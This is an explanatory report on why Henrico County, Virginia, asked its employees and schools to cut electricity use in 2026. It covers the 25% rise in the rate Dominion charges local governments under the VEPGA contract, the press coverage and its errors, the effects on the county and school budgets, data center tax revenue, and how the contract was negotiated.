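# Why Henrico County, Virginia, asked its staff and schools to save electricity in 2026

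## What the county asked, and how its electricity is priced

Henrico is a suburban county of more than 350,000 people on the edge of Richmond, the capital of Virginia. Its government and school system buy their electricity from Dominion Energy Virginia (Dominion), the utility that supplies most of the eastern part of the state. On July 1, 2026, their price rose about 25%. Five days earlier, the county manager, John Vithoulkas, had asked employees to use less electricity. Within a week the request was national news, mostly as a story about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and 37 of them are in Henrico.

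### The email of June 26

Vithoulkas (2026), the county's chief administrator, sent *Message from the County Manager* to everyone on the county's email system. He told staff that the electricity rate for all county and school buildings would rise by 25% on July 1, 2026. He put the extra cost at $5 million for the fiscal year ending June 30, 2027, and warned that he expected more increases in later years.

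He then asked employees to do five things. They should turn off the lights whenever they leave their workspace, shut down their computers at the end of each workday, and adjust any window blinds to keep out the sun's heat. They should also unplug appliances, chargers and other electrical devices they are not using, and limit or stop their use of space heaters, since a typical one costs the county $150 to $300 a year to run.

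The reason he gave was that the county could spend every dollar saved on staff and services. He mentioned that departments were already looking for ways to cut their expenses by 3%. He also recalled the savings that staff had made during the Great Recession, and pointed to the rooftop solar panels on many county buildings and to 15 years of new construction under LEED, a certification program for buildings that use less energy. He did not mention data centers or any shortage of power.

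The five steps were voluntary, according to the Henrico Citizen (2026), a local news site, and Vithoulkas called them "slight adjustments". Henrico County's *2023 Office Employee Energy Tips* (2023) had already given much the same advice on lights, blinds and desk heaters, though it recommended only sleep mode for computers. It also included a thermostat standard (no warmer than 72°F in winter, no cooler than 72°F in summer); Vithoulkas did not mention thermostats. When the Citizen asked about the email, Ben Sheppard, the county's communications director, replied that it "represents good fiscal stewardship and good environmental stewardship", and called both core values of the county.

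The 25% increase was a rounded average. Henrico belongs to the Virginia Energy Purchasing Governmental Association (VEPGA), through which about 170 local governments, school systems and public authorities negotiate a shared contract with Dominion. The Virginia Association of Counties (VACo) gave the exact overall increase as 24.9% in *Localities in Dominion Energy Territory to Experience an Overall Rate Increase* (2026). It added that the effect on each member depends on its rate schedules, the lists of charges for particular types of account such as schools or streetlights, so the Citizen's statement that every member faces the same 25% is slightly oversimplified. Vithoulkas had good reason to warn about later years, because VACo told members to expect at least another 12% on July 1, 2027, and called even that figure "likely optimistic".

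The new rates took effect on schedule, although the two sides did not sign the contract until July 15. They had agreed on June 30 to apply the rates on an interim basis from the next day, according to *July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2028, VEPGA Contract Overview*, a memo from the association's chair and vice-chair (Burr and Lord, 2026).

### From a staff email to national news

The Henrico Citizen published its story on June 30, and the Richmond television station WTVR (2026) carried the opening the same day. The Citizen reported that county officials had privately attributed at least part of the increase to rising fuel costs and had not tied it to data centers. It also reported that state regulators had linked a separate increase in household rates to data center growth, but that nobody had publicly addressed whether the same pressures had affected the county's rate.

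Gault (2026) brought the story to readers outside Richmond with *County With 37 Data Centers Asks Schools to ‘Conserve Electricity’*, published on the technology site 404 Media, also on June 30. He quoted most of the email and also reported the county's 37 data centers, the 17 more that developers plan to build, residents' complaints about their own bills, and the general claim that data centers push up the cost of power for everyone nearby. The county did not answer his request for comment. Gault quoted no one who attributed this particular increase to data centers, and his headline mentions the data centers and the request to schools without saying that one led to the other.

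Other writers explicitly linked the increase to data centers. The same day, the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily published 星島日報's *維珍尼亞州亨利科縣數據中心致電費飆升25%，政府要求學校及員工節約用電* (2026), whose headline attributes the 25% jump to data centers. (The page's address repeats Gault's English headline word for word, which suggests that the story came from Gault's report.) On July 1 Ferreira (2026), in *Virginia county asks all employees, including schools, to conserve power*, drew on Gault's report for Tom's Hardware and mentioned both "AI-driven electricity price hikes" and the state's 400-plus data centers in the headline. In the Washington Examiner that day, Zimmermann (2026), in *Virginia county asks employees to ‘turn off’ lights as electricity rates jump*, named two causes: demand from data centers, and fuel costs that the war in Iran had made worse. Of all the early summaries, Zimmermann's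 is closest to the account Burr and Lord gave VEPGA's members on July 17, which named fuel as the largest component of the increase and said that growing demand, mainly from data centers, had raised the price of generating capacity. It is harder to determine how much weight each cause deserves, and the contract's own figures are the place to start.

The 25% increase applies to public bodies that buy electricity from Dominion through VEPGA. *Virginia School Divisions, Municipalities Face 25% Electric Bill Spike* (The Connection, 2026) states that residential customers are not included. McGreevy (2026), in *Virginia county urges power saving measures amid 25% electricity rate hike*, was therefore wrong to write for Fox Business on July 3 that rates were soaring "25% across Virginia". The article does acknowledge further down that Vithoulkas had not cited data centers. Household bills also rose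 on July 1, as Saller (2026) complained to Fredericksburg readers in *Another Data-Center-Driven Rate Increase from Dominion*, but under separate rates.

Some reports also misstated whom Vithoulkas had asked and how firmly. The headline of TechRadar's *Virginia county tells schools, businesses to 'conserve electricity'* (2026) includes businesses, but the article's first sentence correctly refers to public sector employees. TechRadar called the requests "demands", and the summary on McGreevy's page says the manager ordered "strict energy cutbacks", which overstates a note about blinds and phone chargers. TechRadar also conflated the email with Vithoulkas's July 1 request that residents take shorter showers and turn off lawn sprinklers because of a drought.

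The coverage was also imprecise about dates, though less seriously. The Citizen first says the email was sent "on the eve of a new fiscal year", which would be June 30, but gives the right date in the next sentence. The line under Gault's headline says the county expects higher costs "next year". That is true of the fiscal year, which began the following morning, but readers could easily take it to mean 2027.

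Vithoulkas's email asked for lower electricity use all year round to hold down a bill, but the most misleading version of the story turned a price increase into a shortage. In Boing Boing's *County with 37 data centers tells schools to turn off lights*, Henrico asks its offices to cut back as the local grid "struggles to meet" the demand of its data centers. Neither Vithoulkas nor the county had declared any such thing. The mistake is understandable because the regional grid was under strain that week, during a heat wave that ran from June 29 to July 5. The emergency steps that PJM (2026), the grid's operator, lists for those days range from hot weather alerts to emergency cuts in demand. PJM made those cuts by calling on customers who are paid in advance for agreeing to use less in an emergency. It activated them on the afternoon of July 3 to raise its reserves, according to the American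 Public Power Association. Other customers did not have to do anything under the hot weather alert, News From The States reported, although some utilities in Maryland asked theirs to save power voluntarily. All of this began after Vithoulkas had sent his email.

### Dominion, its regulator and the regional grid

Three organizations help determine what electricity costs in Henrico. Dominion, legally named Virginia Electric and Power Company, owns power plants and the wires that run to its customers, and sends the bills. It has 2.5 million customers in Virginia, according to Axios' *Richmond power bills jump after rate hike and deep freeze* (2026).

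The State Corporation Commission (SCC), the state regulator, decides what Dominion may charge homes and ordinary businesses, which the industry calls jurisdictional customers. In November 2025 the SCC approved an increase that it expected to add about $11.24 a month to a typical household's bill. (Gault attributed that decision to the state legislature.) Henrico's offices and schools are non-jurisdictional customers whose rates come from the VEPGA contract, so a ruling about household bills does not change their rates directly.

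PJM operates the high-voltage grid for 13 states, including Virginia, and Washington, DC, and runs the wholesale markets in which utilities and generators trade electricity. It keeps supply and demand in balance from minute to minute, but it owns no power plants and does not bill households. Dominion is less exposed to those markets than many other PJM members. It generates much of its own power, as Axios' *Richmond electric bills up 36% since 2022, new data shows* (2026) explains, so its customers have avoided some of the steeper price increases elsewhere in the mid-Atlantic, but not all of them, because Dominion still buys part of its electricity and capacity from others.

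### Energy, load and the parts of a price

A kilowatt (kW) measures how fast a device or building uses energy at a given moment, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) measures the energy used over time. The demand on the grid at a given moment is called its load. A 1.5 kW space heater adds 1.5 kW to the load as soon as someone switches it on. If it runs at full power for an eight-hour workday, it uses 12 kWh.

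The same distinction applies to a whole region. PJM's load reached an estimated record of about 168 gigawatts, or 168 million kilowatts, between 5 and 6 pm on July 2 (Micek, 2026). The previous record, set in August 2006, was about 166 gigawatts. A peak like that lasts about an hour, but the grid needs enough power plants and wires to meet it, and much of that equipment is used less during the rest of the year. The price of electricity has to cover this equipment as well as the energy customers use.

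The largest part of the price is usually the base rate, which pays for power plants, wires, operations and the utility's profit. A separate fuel charge covers what Dominion spends on natural gas, other fuels and electricity bought from other producers. Dominion earns no profit on this charge, which is based on a forecast of fuel costs. For households, Saller explains, Dominion compares what it spent with what it collected and adjusts the charge every year. If it collected too little, customers later repay the shortfall, which is called an under-recovery. The fuel charge can therefore jump both because fuel has become more expensive and because the previous year's charge was too low.

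Capacity is a power plant owner's commitment to have the plant available when demand is highest. The owner is paid for that commitment whether the plant runs for 5,000 hours in the year or 50, and is paid separately for the electricity it produces. VEPGA's members may never see the word "capacity" on a bill, because Burr and Lord count the capacity that Dominion purchases as part of the base rate.

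The last part of the price is the riders, extra charges that each recover one particular cost. VACo gives the example of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which requires power plants to buy allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit. A utility can pass that expense on through a separate rider without changing the base rate.

An invented bill shows how the parts add up. Suppose a small county office uses 10,000 kWh in a month and never draws more than 40 kW at once. As is common for larger buildings, its base rate combines a charge of $10 for each kilowatt of its highest load ($400) with a charge of 3 cents for each kilowatt-hour ($300). Fuel costs 2 cents per kilowatt-hour and riders cost 1 cent. A year later, the base rate is 10% higher, the fuel charge is 90% higher and the riders are unchanged.

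| Part of the invented bill | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, without purchased capacity | $650 | $690 |
| Purchased capacity, inside the base rate | $50 | $80 |
| Fuel charge | $200 | $380 |
| Riders | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $1,000 | $1,250 |

The total bill rose by 25%, although no single part rose by exactly 25%. Fuel, a fifth of the first year's bill, accounts for $180 of the $250 increase. The capacity charge rose by more than half but added only $30 because it was small in the first year.

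The bill also depends on when people use electricity. In the second year, running the space heater for a full workday uses 12 kWh, which costs about 97 cents in base, fuel and rider charges. If the heater is running when the office reaches its highest load of the month, it raises that peak by 1.5 kW, which adds another $16.50 to the month's bill at the new price of $11 per kilowatt.

Bacon's Rebellion (2026), a Virginia policy blog, put a Henrico household's bill for 1,000 kWh at $171.51 at the beginning of 2026, including local taxes. The current fuel charge was $29.68 of that, or about a sixth.

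## What the increase does to the county and school budgets

If a 25% increase costs $5 million, Henrico's government and schools had been paying about $20 million a year for electricity and would now pay about $25 million. Vithoulkas gave rounded figures, so the earlier bill could have been roughly $18 million to $22 million.

Henrico County's *County of Henrico, Virginia Proposed Budget* (2026) puts the general fund at $1,399,887,041 for fiscal year 2027 (July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2027). The fund pays for schools, police, fire protection and most other services, and the $5 million electricity increase is only 0.36% of it. But salaries and existing services take up nearly all of the fund, so the increase is a larger share of the money the county could still reallocate. The general fund grew by 3.3%, or about $45 million, and about 83% of the growth went to education and public safety, according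 to Henrico County's *Henrico’s proposed budget prioritizes investments in education, public safety, facilities* (2026).

| Yardstick for fiscal year 2027 | Amount | The $5 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| General fund | $1.4 billion | 0.36% |
| Growth in the general fund | about $45 million | 11% |
| Savings from the 3% target | $39.8 million | 13% |
| One cent on the real estate tax | about $6 million | 83% |

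Henrico's officials themselves use the measure in the last row. The county taxes real estate at 83 cents per $100 of assessed value, and a one-cent change costs or saves the owner of a $400,000 house $40 a year. When Vithoulkas proposed the previous year's budget, he set a goal of finding savings worth about one cent on the tax rate, or $6 million, without harming services or laying anyone off. A committee of 19 employees began looking for them in June 2025, according to Henrico County's *Fiscal Wellness* (2026). The electricity increase would use up five-sixths of those savings.

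By March 2026 the county needed much more than that. Vithoulkas gave each department a savings target equal to 3% of its approved budget for the previous year, which produced the $39.8 million. Other measures brought the savings to nearly $59 million. He needed all of it to balance the budget he proposed that month, so the 3% he mentioned in his June email was not spare money for the electricity bill.

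### Slower growth in taxes and state aid

Henrico's property market was cooling, and the assessed value of existing real estate rose by only 1.54%, according to the *County of Henrico, Virginia Notice of Proposed Real Property Tax Increase* (2026). The unchanged rate of 83 cents counts as an increase in the notice because 82 cents would have raised as much as the year before. Each cent of the tax rate raises $6 million, so the tax brings in about $500 million, and growth of 1.54% is worth roughly $7.5 million. The electricity increase alone would use up two-thirds of that, though new construction also adds some revenue.

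State aid for schools was the other problem. Under the governor's proposed budget, Henrico's share would fall by nearly $1.5 million to $448.4 million, while Prince William and Chesterfield counties would each gain tens of millions. Axios' *Henrico and Chesterfield propose bigger budgets with raises* (2026) reported that Henrico officials blamed the county's economic growth and its tax cut the year before, which they said had led the state to recalculate how much help the county needed. When the supervisors, the county's elected board, adopted the budget in April, state aid was $12.3 million below the initial estimates, according to Henrico County's *April 14 meeting recap* (2026). This gap is larger than the proposed cut because the county had expected its aid to grow.

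The schools' general fund budget still grew by $25 million, to $789 million, and almost 98% of the growth came from local money. Most of the $25 million pays for things other than the lost $1.5 million, including a 3% raise, higher health insurance costs and new positions, although Axios describes it as making up for that loss.

The savings target also applied to the schools, which had to find $22.9 million. *Henrico School Board to vote on county's adopted $971-million schools budget* (Hardy, 2026) reports that they put 62 new positions on hold as a result. The total school budget of $971 million, which includes cafeterias, grants and debt payments, was about $4.2 million less than the School Board had first proposed. Supervisors and some School Board members were also arguing over teachers for students learning English. Supervisor Dan Schmitt said the School Board could find the $6 million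 for those positions by adjusting its own budget, and noted that this was less than 1% of the total. A $5 million increase in electricity costs is an even smaller percentage, but it is more than the roughly $4.2 million difference between the School Board's proposal and the adopted budget.

### How much of the increase was already in the budget

Schools account for most of Henrico's public electricity use. They budgeted $14.6 million for electric services in fiscal year 2027, 17% more than in the previous year's approved budget, according to the Henrico Citizen. The previous year's figure was therefore about $12.5 million, or a little over 60% of the county's implied total.

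The newspaper also quoted a line about $3 million for higher utility rates. It appears in Henrico County's *Education*, the schools chapter of the approved budget, which sets the money aside for "utility rate increases for existing, new and renovated buildings". The chapter doesn't list electricity separately and gives only a general fund total of $83.4 million for all operating costs, so the Citizen's report is the only source here for the $14.6 million.

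The $3 million increase for utilities probably includes the increase of about $2.1 million in the electricity line, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. Some of the money is for powering new space rather than covering higher prices. The county was replacing two elementary schools, renovating a third and opening an environmental education center. According to Citizen Portal, which publishes machine-written summaries of public meetings, a school budget presentation in February already included about $3 million more for utilities "as the system adds space".

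The figures below split the bill between the schools and the rest of the government to show roughly what the budget left uncovered, assuming both use as much electricity as before. The government's share is the $20 million minus the schools' earlier budget.

| | Schools | Rest of the government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier annual bill | $12.5 million | $7.5 million | $20 million |
| Cost of a 25% increase | $3.1 million | $1.9 million | $5 million |
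| Increase already in the budget | $2.1 million | some, amount not itemized | at least $2.1 million |

The adopted budget already covers part of the $5 million, which is Vithoulkas's estimate of how much the county's costs would rise. The schools had provided for a good part of their share and would be about $1 million short. For the government's own buildings, the Citizen found only a note in the budget, with no amount, that the county had adjusted maintenance and utilities for rising rates. The unfunded part of the increase is about $1 million if that adjustment covered the whole $1.9 million, and closer to $3 million if it covered almost none.

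The shortfall could be larger, because utility costs were already running over budget before the new rates began. In June 2026 the county added $2 million to the previous year's budget for maintenance, repairs and utilities in its own buildings, according to Henrico County's *Amendments to FY2025-26 Annual Fiscal Plan* (2026). It added another $8.56 million for the schools to cover the same three costs and a program of career raises. The county did not say how much of either sum was for electricity. If the schools had spent more than $12.5 million on it, part of their 17% increase only raised the budget to what they were already spending.

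### A budget adopted before the price was known

The supervisors received the proposed budget on March 10, held a public hearing on March 24 and adopted the plan on April 14. Another 11 weeks passed before VEPGA and Dominion agreed to start charging the new rates. The county's budget writers knew rates were going up and budgeted for an increase, but they had to choose the amount before the price was final.

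The state budget was also unsettled in April. Legislators argued for months over whether to keep a state sales tax exemption for data centers that saves the industry an estimated $1.6 billion a year, and Virginia came close to its first government shutdown, according to Henrico Citizen's *As Va. officials weigh data center pushback*. The exemption survived, and the state budget took effect on July 1, the same day as the new electricity rates. Henrico therefore set its school budget without final figures for state funding, its largest source of school money, or for electricity, one of the schools' main running costs.

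Henrico can amend its budget during the year. The June amendments added almost $30 million to the general fund budget for the year then ending, including $7.5 million for overtime in the fire division. Most of the money for county departments came from the fund balance, money left over from earlier years, while the schools' addition came from state revenue and the county's meals tax. Henrico could cover an electricity shortfall of $1 million to $3 million in the same way without cutting any service. However, money in reserve can be spent only once, and the higher rates will still apply next year.

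The further 12% increase that VACo expects in 2027 should be easier to plan for. On a bill of $25 million it would add $3 million a year, so Henrico would pay about $28 million for electricity that used to cost $20 million. The Connection notes that the 12% assumes no further rise in fuel costs or riders. The county's budget writers will therefore need to guess again.

### What Henrico collects from data centers

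Data centers may add to Henrico's electricity costs, but they also pay taxes to the county. They pay real estate tax on their land and buildings, and a separate yearly tax on the computers and other equipment inside.

The county has changed the equipment tax twice. In April 2017 the supervisors cut the rate from $3.50 to $0.40 per $100 of assessed value. That gave Henrico the lowest data center tax of any Virginia locality with more than 25,000 people, according to the Henrico Economic Development Authority's *Henrico County Board of Supervisors Approves Substantial Tax Rate Cut* (2017). Vithoulkas, who was already county manager, said the new rate would attract more businesses, high-paying jobs and investment. An executive of QTS, a data center company with a site in the county, welcomed the cut and listed "reliable, affordable energy" among Henrico's other attractions.

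Eight years later the county decided that the industry no longer needed such a large discount. In April 2025 the supervisors unanimously approved a budget that raised the rate to $2.60. Henrico County's *Henrico’s proposed budget offers sweeping tax relief for homeowners, businesses* (2025) projected that the change would bring in another $13.6 million a year and noted that $2.60 was still below the state average of $3.09 and at least a dollar below the rates in northern Virginia. The rate stayed at $2.60 in 2026.

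Other businesses in Henrico pay $3.35 on their equipment. In Henrico Citizen's *Henrico supervisors review budget proposal, hear from residents* (2025), Justin Crawford, the county's budget director, acknowledged that data centers were "still receiving a tax break". The break is larger than the difference in rates, because the county also writes down the value of data center equipment faster. According to Henrico EDA's *Henrico County Tax Summary* (2025), a data center's computers are taxed on 50% of their purchase price in the first year, then 30%, 20% and 10%. Another company's computers start at 75% and are still taxed on 18% in the fifth year. Over five years, $1 million of servers would cost a data center about $31,000 in tax and another business about $71,000.

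thekyleashley, in *Virginia Priced the Same Data Center 11 Ways*, a Substack article, cites a comparison by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, the research agency of Virginia's legislature. The agency calculated what various localities would collect over five years from the same data center with $150 million of taxable equipment. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, would collect $9.3 million and Henrico, at its old rate, only $1.3 million. Henrico's result matches the 40-cent rate combined with the slower write-down for ordinary business computers, which suggests that the county introduced the faster schedule later. With today's rate and schedule, Henrico would collect about $4.7 million. That is between three and four times as much as before, although the rate itself is six and a half times as high, and it is still only half of Loudoun's figure.

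Henrico also taxes electricity use, but this brings in almost nothing from data centers because the county caps the tax at $10 a month for commercial and industrial customers. (Virginia's new state tax on data centers' electricity is separate.)

The latest available total for all data center taxes in Henrico dates from May 2024, when the county's 16 data centers generated more than $13 million a year, according to Axios' *Henrico's $60M plan to transform affordable housing* (2024). That alone is over two and a half times the electricity increase. Adding the projected $13.6 million from the higher equipment tax rate gives about $27 million, or more than five times the increase. Revenue may well be higher now, since the county has more than twice as many data centers as in 2024, but the $13.6 million was only a forecast.

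Henrico had committed much of this money before its electricity price rose. The $13.6 million helped pay for an estimated $18.3 million of tax relief in the 2025 budget. The county lowered the real estate rate from 85 to 83 cents, reduced the taxes on vehicles and business equipment, and gave more help to older and disabled homeowners. Even if the forecast was right, the higher data center tax did not cover $4.7 million of the relief, an amount nearly as large as the electricity increase.

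The real estate taxes from data centers go toward housing. In 2024 Henrico started an affordable housing trust fund with $60 million of data center revenue that it had not yet budgeted. The fund helps first-time buyers who earn between 60% and 120% of the area's median income, and the county wants it to provide 750 homes in five years. By August 2026 the county had approved 472 homes and completed 85 sales, the Citizen reported. Yvettrise Hoskie, a single mother who was working while studying for a nursing degree, used the fund for part of her down payment and now pays less for her mortgage than she did for rent.

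The supervisors could still redirect the money, both legally and in practice. They could put future growth in data center revenue toward electricity bills, but they would have to give up something that residents already receive or have been promised. They could also ask the industry for more by raising the equipment rate to the $3.35 that other businesses pay. The $5 million increase in the electricity bill doesn't show that Henrico loses money on its data centers, even if data centers had caused all of it. But the tax revenue shouldn't be treated as uncommitted money that could pay the bill.

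Data center revenue can be much larger, as in Loudoun, where these taxes are projected to reach $1.3 billion in 2027. Loudoun has also lowered its real estate tax rate every year for a decade. These figures come from a report by Chamber of Progress, a think tank funded by the technology industry. The report presents Loudoun as a model for other localities, but the county's supervisors were due to vote in September 2026 on a temporary halt to new data center applications.

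### How other localities are responding

Chesterfield County, on the other side of Richmond, also buys its electricity through VEPGA, but it entered the year in a stronger financial position than Henrico. Its general fund grew by 4.7% to $1.1 billion, state school aid was set to rise, and the county proposed to cut its car tax from $3.35 to $3.25 per $100.

Chesterfield then considered using data center revenue to lower the car tax further. The county expects $31 million to $47 million a year from Google's approved projects once they are fully running, according to Axios' *Chesterfield delays data center plan to cut car taxes* (2026). It would keep its existing data center revenue for the regular budget and use new revenue for the tax cut. Like Henrico in 2025, it would commit the money to tax relief rather than keep it for rising costs such as electricity. In August the supervisors put off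 the decision after they and residents asked for more public input.

Chesterfield has less freedom to raise its data center tax than Henrico had. Its equipment rate is $0.24 per $100, and thekyleashley reports that in 2025 the supervisors guaranteed that rate for 30 years to two companies behind the western data center projects. If a future board raises the rate, the county must pay the companies grants equal to the increase. Henrico had made no such guarantee when it raised its rate from $0.40 to $2.60.

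In northern Virginia, the Town of Herndon and the City of Fairfax told The Connection that they would try to use less electricity. Herndon had begun a program of efficiency projects the year before, which it expects to reduce its electricity use from fiscal year 2027, but it will not count the savings in its budget until the following year. The City of Fairfax pointed to stricter standards for its buildings and a new energy manager, who was due to start looking for improvements in the fall. Neither gave an estimate of what the new rates would cost, and Herndon's spokesman said the effect on construction projects remained to be seen.

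## How local governments buy power, and how the 25% was set

VEPGA has bargained with Dominion for Virginia's local governments since 2002. The Virginia Municipal League, which serves cities and towns, and VACo, which serves counties, pooled their bargaining power to create it, according to The Connection. Members around Richmond include Henrico, Chesterfield, Hanover, Goochland and Powhatan counties and the cities of Richmond and Hopewell, the Henrico Citizen reported. Police stations and schools across these localities therefore get their power under the same contract.

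Local government employees lead VEPGA's negotiations. Steve Burr, the chair, is Arlington County's energy manager, and John Lord, the vice-chair, coordinates energy management for Fairfax County's public schools, according to a VACo podcast interview with them. In 2026 they negotiated alongside an outside consultant and two lawyers. Their July 17 memo to members contains the most detailed account of where the 25% came from, though they were describing their own work and had reason to present it well.

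### Why a contract sets the rates

Virginia generally requires a utility to charge the same rates to everyone who uses its service under similar conditions, and the SCC oversees those rates. Contracts with governments are an exception. The Code of Virginia's *§ 56-232. Public utility and schedules defined* excludes an electric utility's contracts with "municipal corporations or the federal or state government" from the rates the SCC controls, and *§ 56-234. Duty to furnish adequate service at reasonable and uniform rates* exempts them from the rule on uniform charges. In practice, the exception also covers counties and schools. VACo's *New contract with Dominion Energy to purchase electricity will save counties money* (2019) describes government entities' electricity rates in general as outside the SCC's regulation.

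In 1995, legislators narrowed this exception by telling the SCC to regulate the service that certain natural gas companies provide to government buildings, but they did not do the same for electricity.

A separate law, the Code of Virginia's *§ 56-589. Municipal and state aggregation*, lets localities combine the demand of their public buildings to negotiate with the utility that serves their territory, as long as the same utility serves all of the buildings. Henrico and Arlington can therefore bargain with Dominion together, but they could not include a county building that gets its power from another utility.

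Dominion asked the Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC) for $822 million more from jurisdictional rates in 2026 and a further $345 million in 2027, and the SCC determined what it could charge (*Final Order*, 2025). Burr and Lord say a large team of SCC experts needs four to five months to review the figures in such a case. VEPGA's consultants had about two months, and no regulator could order a lower price if Dominion refused to offer one.

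Besides the price, VEPGA can negotiate when an increase begins, how long members have to pay a bill, and how far back Dominion may correct a mistake. It cannot negotiate the cost of fuel, but it did negotiate when its members would pay some of that cost.

### From a late proposal to a signed contract

The SCC case also delayed VEPGA's negotiations. The SCC issued its order on November 25, 2025, and Dominion did not send VEPGA a proposal, or the calculations behind it, until late January. The two sides met on February 5, and VEPGA then warned its members that their rates could rise by up to 32%.

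The consultants reviewed Dominion's calculations in February and March. VACo's *Dominion Energy Rates for Localities to Increase by Up to 30 Percent* (2026) gave counties a slightly lower figure that spring. On April 14, VEPGA's board authorized the team to make a counteroffer. Henrico's supervisors adopted their budget the same day, with an increase for school electricity well below either warning. Burr and Lord acknowledge that the timing of the negotiations does not suit members' budgets.

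VEPGA sent a counteroffer on the general terms in late April and one on the money on May 5. The two sides met again for a full day on May 13 and agreed in principle on both. They had therefore settled most of the increase six weeks before Vithoulkas wrote to Henrico's staff.

Dominion turned the agreement into draft rates in late May, and the two sides exchanged drafts and calculations throughout June. Burr emailed members on June 18 (June 16, according to VACo) that the overall increase would be 24.9%. The old contract expired on June 30, and the interim rates applied until the two sides signed the new one on July 15.

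### What the members agreed to pay

Burr and Lord give the increases in dollars for all VEPGA members combined. The table compares a year at the new rates with a year at the old ones.

| Added cost per year | Dominion's proposal in January | Contract, from July 2026 | Contract, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, without the added capacity | $65.4 million | $42 million | $42 million |
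| Added purchased capacity | none | none | $12 million |
| Fuel charge | $105.7 million | $92 million | $146 million to $148 million |
| Total | $171.1 million | $134 million | $200 million to $202 million |
| Increase over the old bills | 32% | 25% | about 37% |

The last column shows the $92 million plus the fuel costs that Dominion agreed to postpone, assuming that the rest of the fuel charge stays the same. It has a range because Burr and Lord put the postponed amount at "over $54 million" in one place and at least $56 million in another.

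Burr and Lord do not say what members were paying before, but it can be calculated from their figures. If $134 million is 24.9% of the old bills, those bills came to about $538 million a year. Dominion's January proposal supports this estimate, since its $171.1 million is 31.8% of $538 million and VEPGA had warned of an increase of up to 32%.

Fuel accounts for $92 million of the $134 million increase, or 69%. Dominion's original request for $105.7 million would have raised the fuel charge by 111%, which means members had been paying about $95 million a year for fuel, less than a fifth of their bills. The contract nearly doubles that, to about $187 million, and raises the rest of the bill by about 9.5%.

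If Henrico's accounts are typical of the membership, about $3.4 million of its extra $5 million is for fuel and about $1.6 million is for the base rate. The county accounts for less than 4% of what VEPGA's members spend on electricity, so its own mix could differ from the average.

### How much VEPGA saved, and how much it postponed

Dominion first asked for $65.4 million a year more in base rates, or $130.8 million over two years. During the talks it added $12 million for purchased capacity, which had become more expensive across the region, bringing the request to $142.8 million. Members agreed to pay $96 million, which is nearly $47 million less over the two years, or $23.4 million less a year. Henrico's share of that reduction would be about $0.9 million a year.

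All of the savings came from the original base rate request. The contract includes the full $12 million for capacity, but members do not start paying it until July 2027. They pay $42 million more in the first year and $54 million more in the second, so only the $12 million difference is delayed. Burr and Lord write that they delayed more than half of the $96 million by a year, which makes the delay sound larger than it was.

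An opening offer is also a poor baseline for measuring savings, because the utility chooses it. In 2019 Dominion first asked VEPGA for an increase of $9.25 million a year, or $27.75 million over a three-year contract. VACo reported that the final agreement saved members about $32.55 million compared with that offer. If the two figures cover the same costs, VEPGA negotiated away the whole increase and got slightly lower base rates than before. In 2026 Dominion's opening request was seven times as large per year as in 2019, and VEPGA removed about a third of the amount Dominion eventually sought.

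The fuel deferral did more than the base rate savings to bring the first increase down to 25%. After an unusually cold January, the under-recovery grew much faster than Dominion had forecast. By May, the fuel increase needed for the coming year had grown from $105.7 million to at least $146 million, judging by the $92 million that members agreed to pay now and the $54 million later. Together with the original base rate request, that would have raised their bills by about 39%. The lower base rate reduced this to 35%, and postponing the fuel costs reduced it further to 25%. Members therefore still owe about 70% of the first-year reduction.

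The delay has some value because Dominion is charging no interest. Borrowing $54 million for a year at 5%, for example, would cost $2.7 million. Burr and Lord call the delay a "significant accommodation".

Jurisdictional customers are repaying their own fuel shortfall differently. Dominion proposed to spread about $1.2 billion of it over seven to ten years, with interest, and in September 2026 the SCC approved a plan to recover $1 billion through bonds (Locke, 2026, *Regulators approved Dominion Energy's plan to recover $1B in fuel costs*). These customers are also still paying off bonds for fuel costs from 2022. VEPGA's members have no part in either arrangement. Paying sooner saves them years of interest but makes the increase steeper now, so comparing their 25% with the increase in a household bill can be misleading.

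### Whether the contract is a better deal than the SCC's rates

Members cannot yet tell whether they would have paid less under the SCC's rates. VEPGA asked Dominion, as the old contract allowed, to calculate what all of its members' accounts would cost at those rates. Burr and Lord did not include the result in their memo, but they promised members more information.

They also warned that such a comparison is only a snapshot, because the two sets of base rates change on different dates. VEPGA's changed in July 2025 and July 2026 and will change again in July 2027. The jurisdictional rates rose in January 2026, will rise again in January 2027, and could change again in January 2028 after another SCC case. A comparison made in late 2026, for instance, would include VEPGA's latest increase but not the jurisdictional increase due in January 2027.

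VACo reported in 2019 that VEPGA's consultants estimated the association saved its members together millions of dollars a year. On bills of more than $500 million, a few million dollars would be about 1%. The new contract requires Dominion to provide another comparison by February 15, 2028, using the base rates in force that January. The comparison should be useful to VEPGA in the next negotiation, because it is due four and a half months before the contract expires.

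VEPGA also won some changes unrelated to price. Members now have 60 days, instead of 30, to pay before a bill counts as late. Dominion can correct undercharges only for the past 12 months, but it must still correct overcharges going back 36 months. Dominion tried and failed to end consolidated billing, and the contract leaves the terms for solar power and minimum charges largely unchanged. On several other issues, such as rates for charging electric vehicles, Dominion promised only to meet with members to discuss the options.

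### Why the increase differs by rate schedule

VEPGA's members agreed to a total of $134 million, but Dominion collects it through separate rate schedules, and some, including the one for streetlights, rose by more than the 24.9% average. Under the previous contract, the two sides had agreed in concept to bring each schedule closer to its cost of service, meaning what Dominion spends to supply that type of account. Streetlight rates were below this cost, so other accounts were covering part of it. Streetlight rates are still below the full cost after the increase, which suggests that they could rise faster than average again.

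The jump in the fuel charge can also affect some accounts more than others. If fuel rose by 97% and everything else by 9.5%, the averages for the whole contract, an account that spent 10% of its bill on fuel would pay about 18% more, while one that spent 25% would pay about 31% more. A building that uses electricity steadily around the clock tends to be closer to the second case, because its demand charges are small compared with the energy it uses.

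Vithoulkas's $5 million estimate could be somewhat high or low, depending on Henrico's mix of schools, offices and streetlights, even if the county uses as much electricity as before.

Some members may be able to lower their bills by switching schedules. By the end of 2026, Dominion must send comparisons to certain members that would save money on a different VEPGA schedule. The contract also clarifies that a school can use Schedule 110 even if it has gas in its kitchen.

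### What July 2027 will add

Burr and Lord explain that the further increase of at least 12% comes from the $12 million for capacity and the postponed fuel costs, which total $66 million to $68 million.

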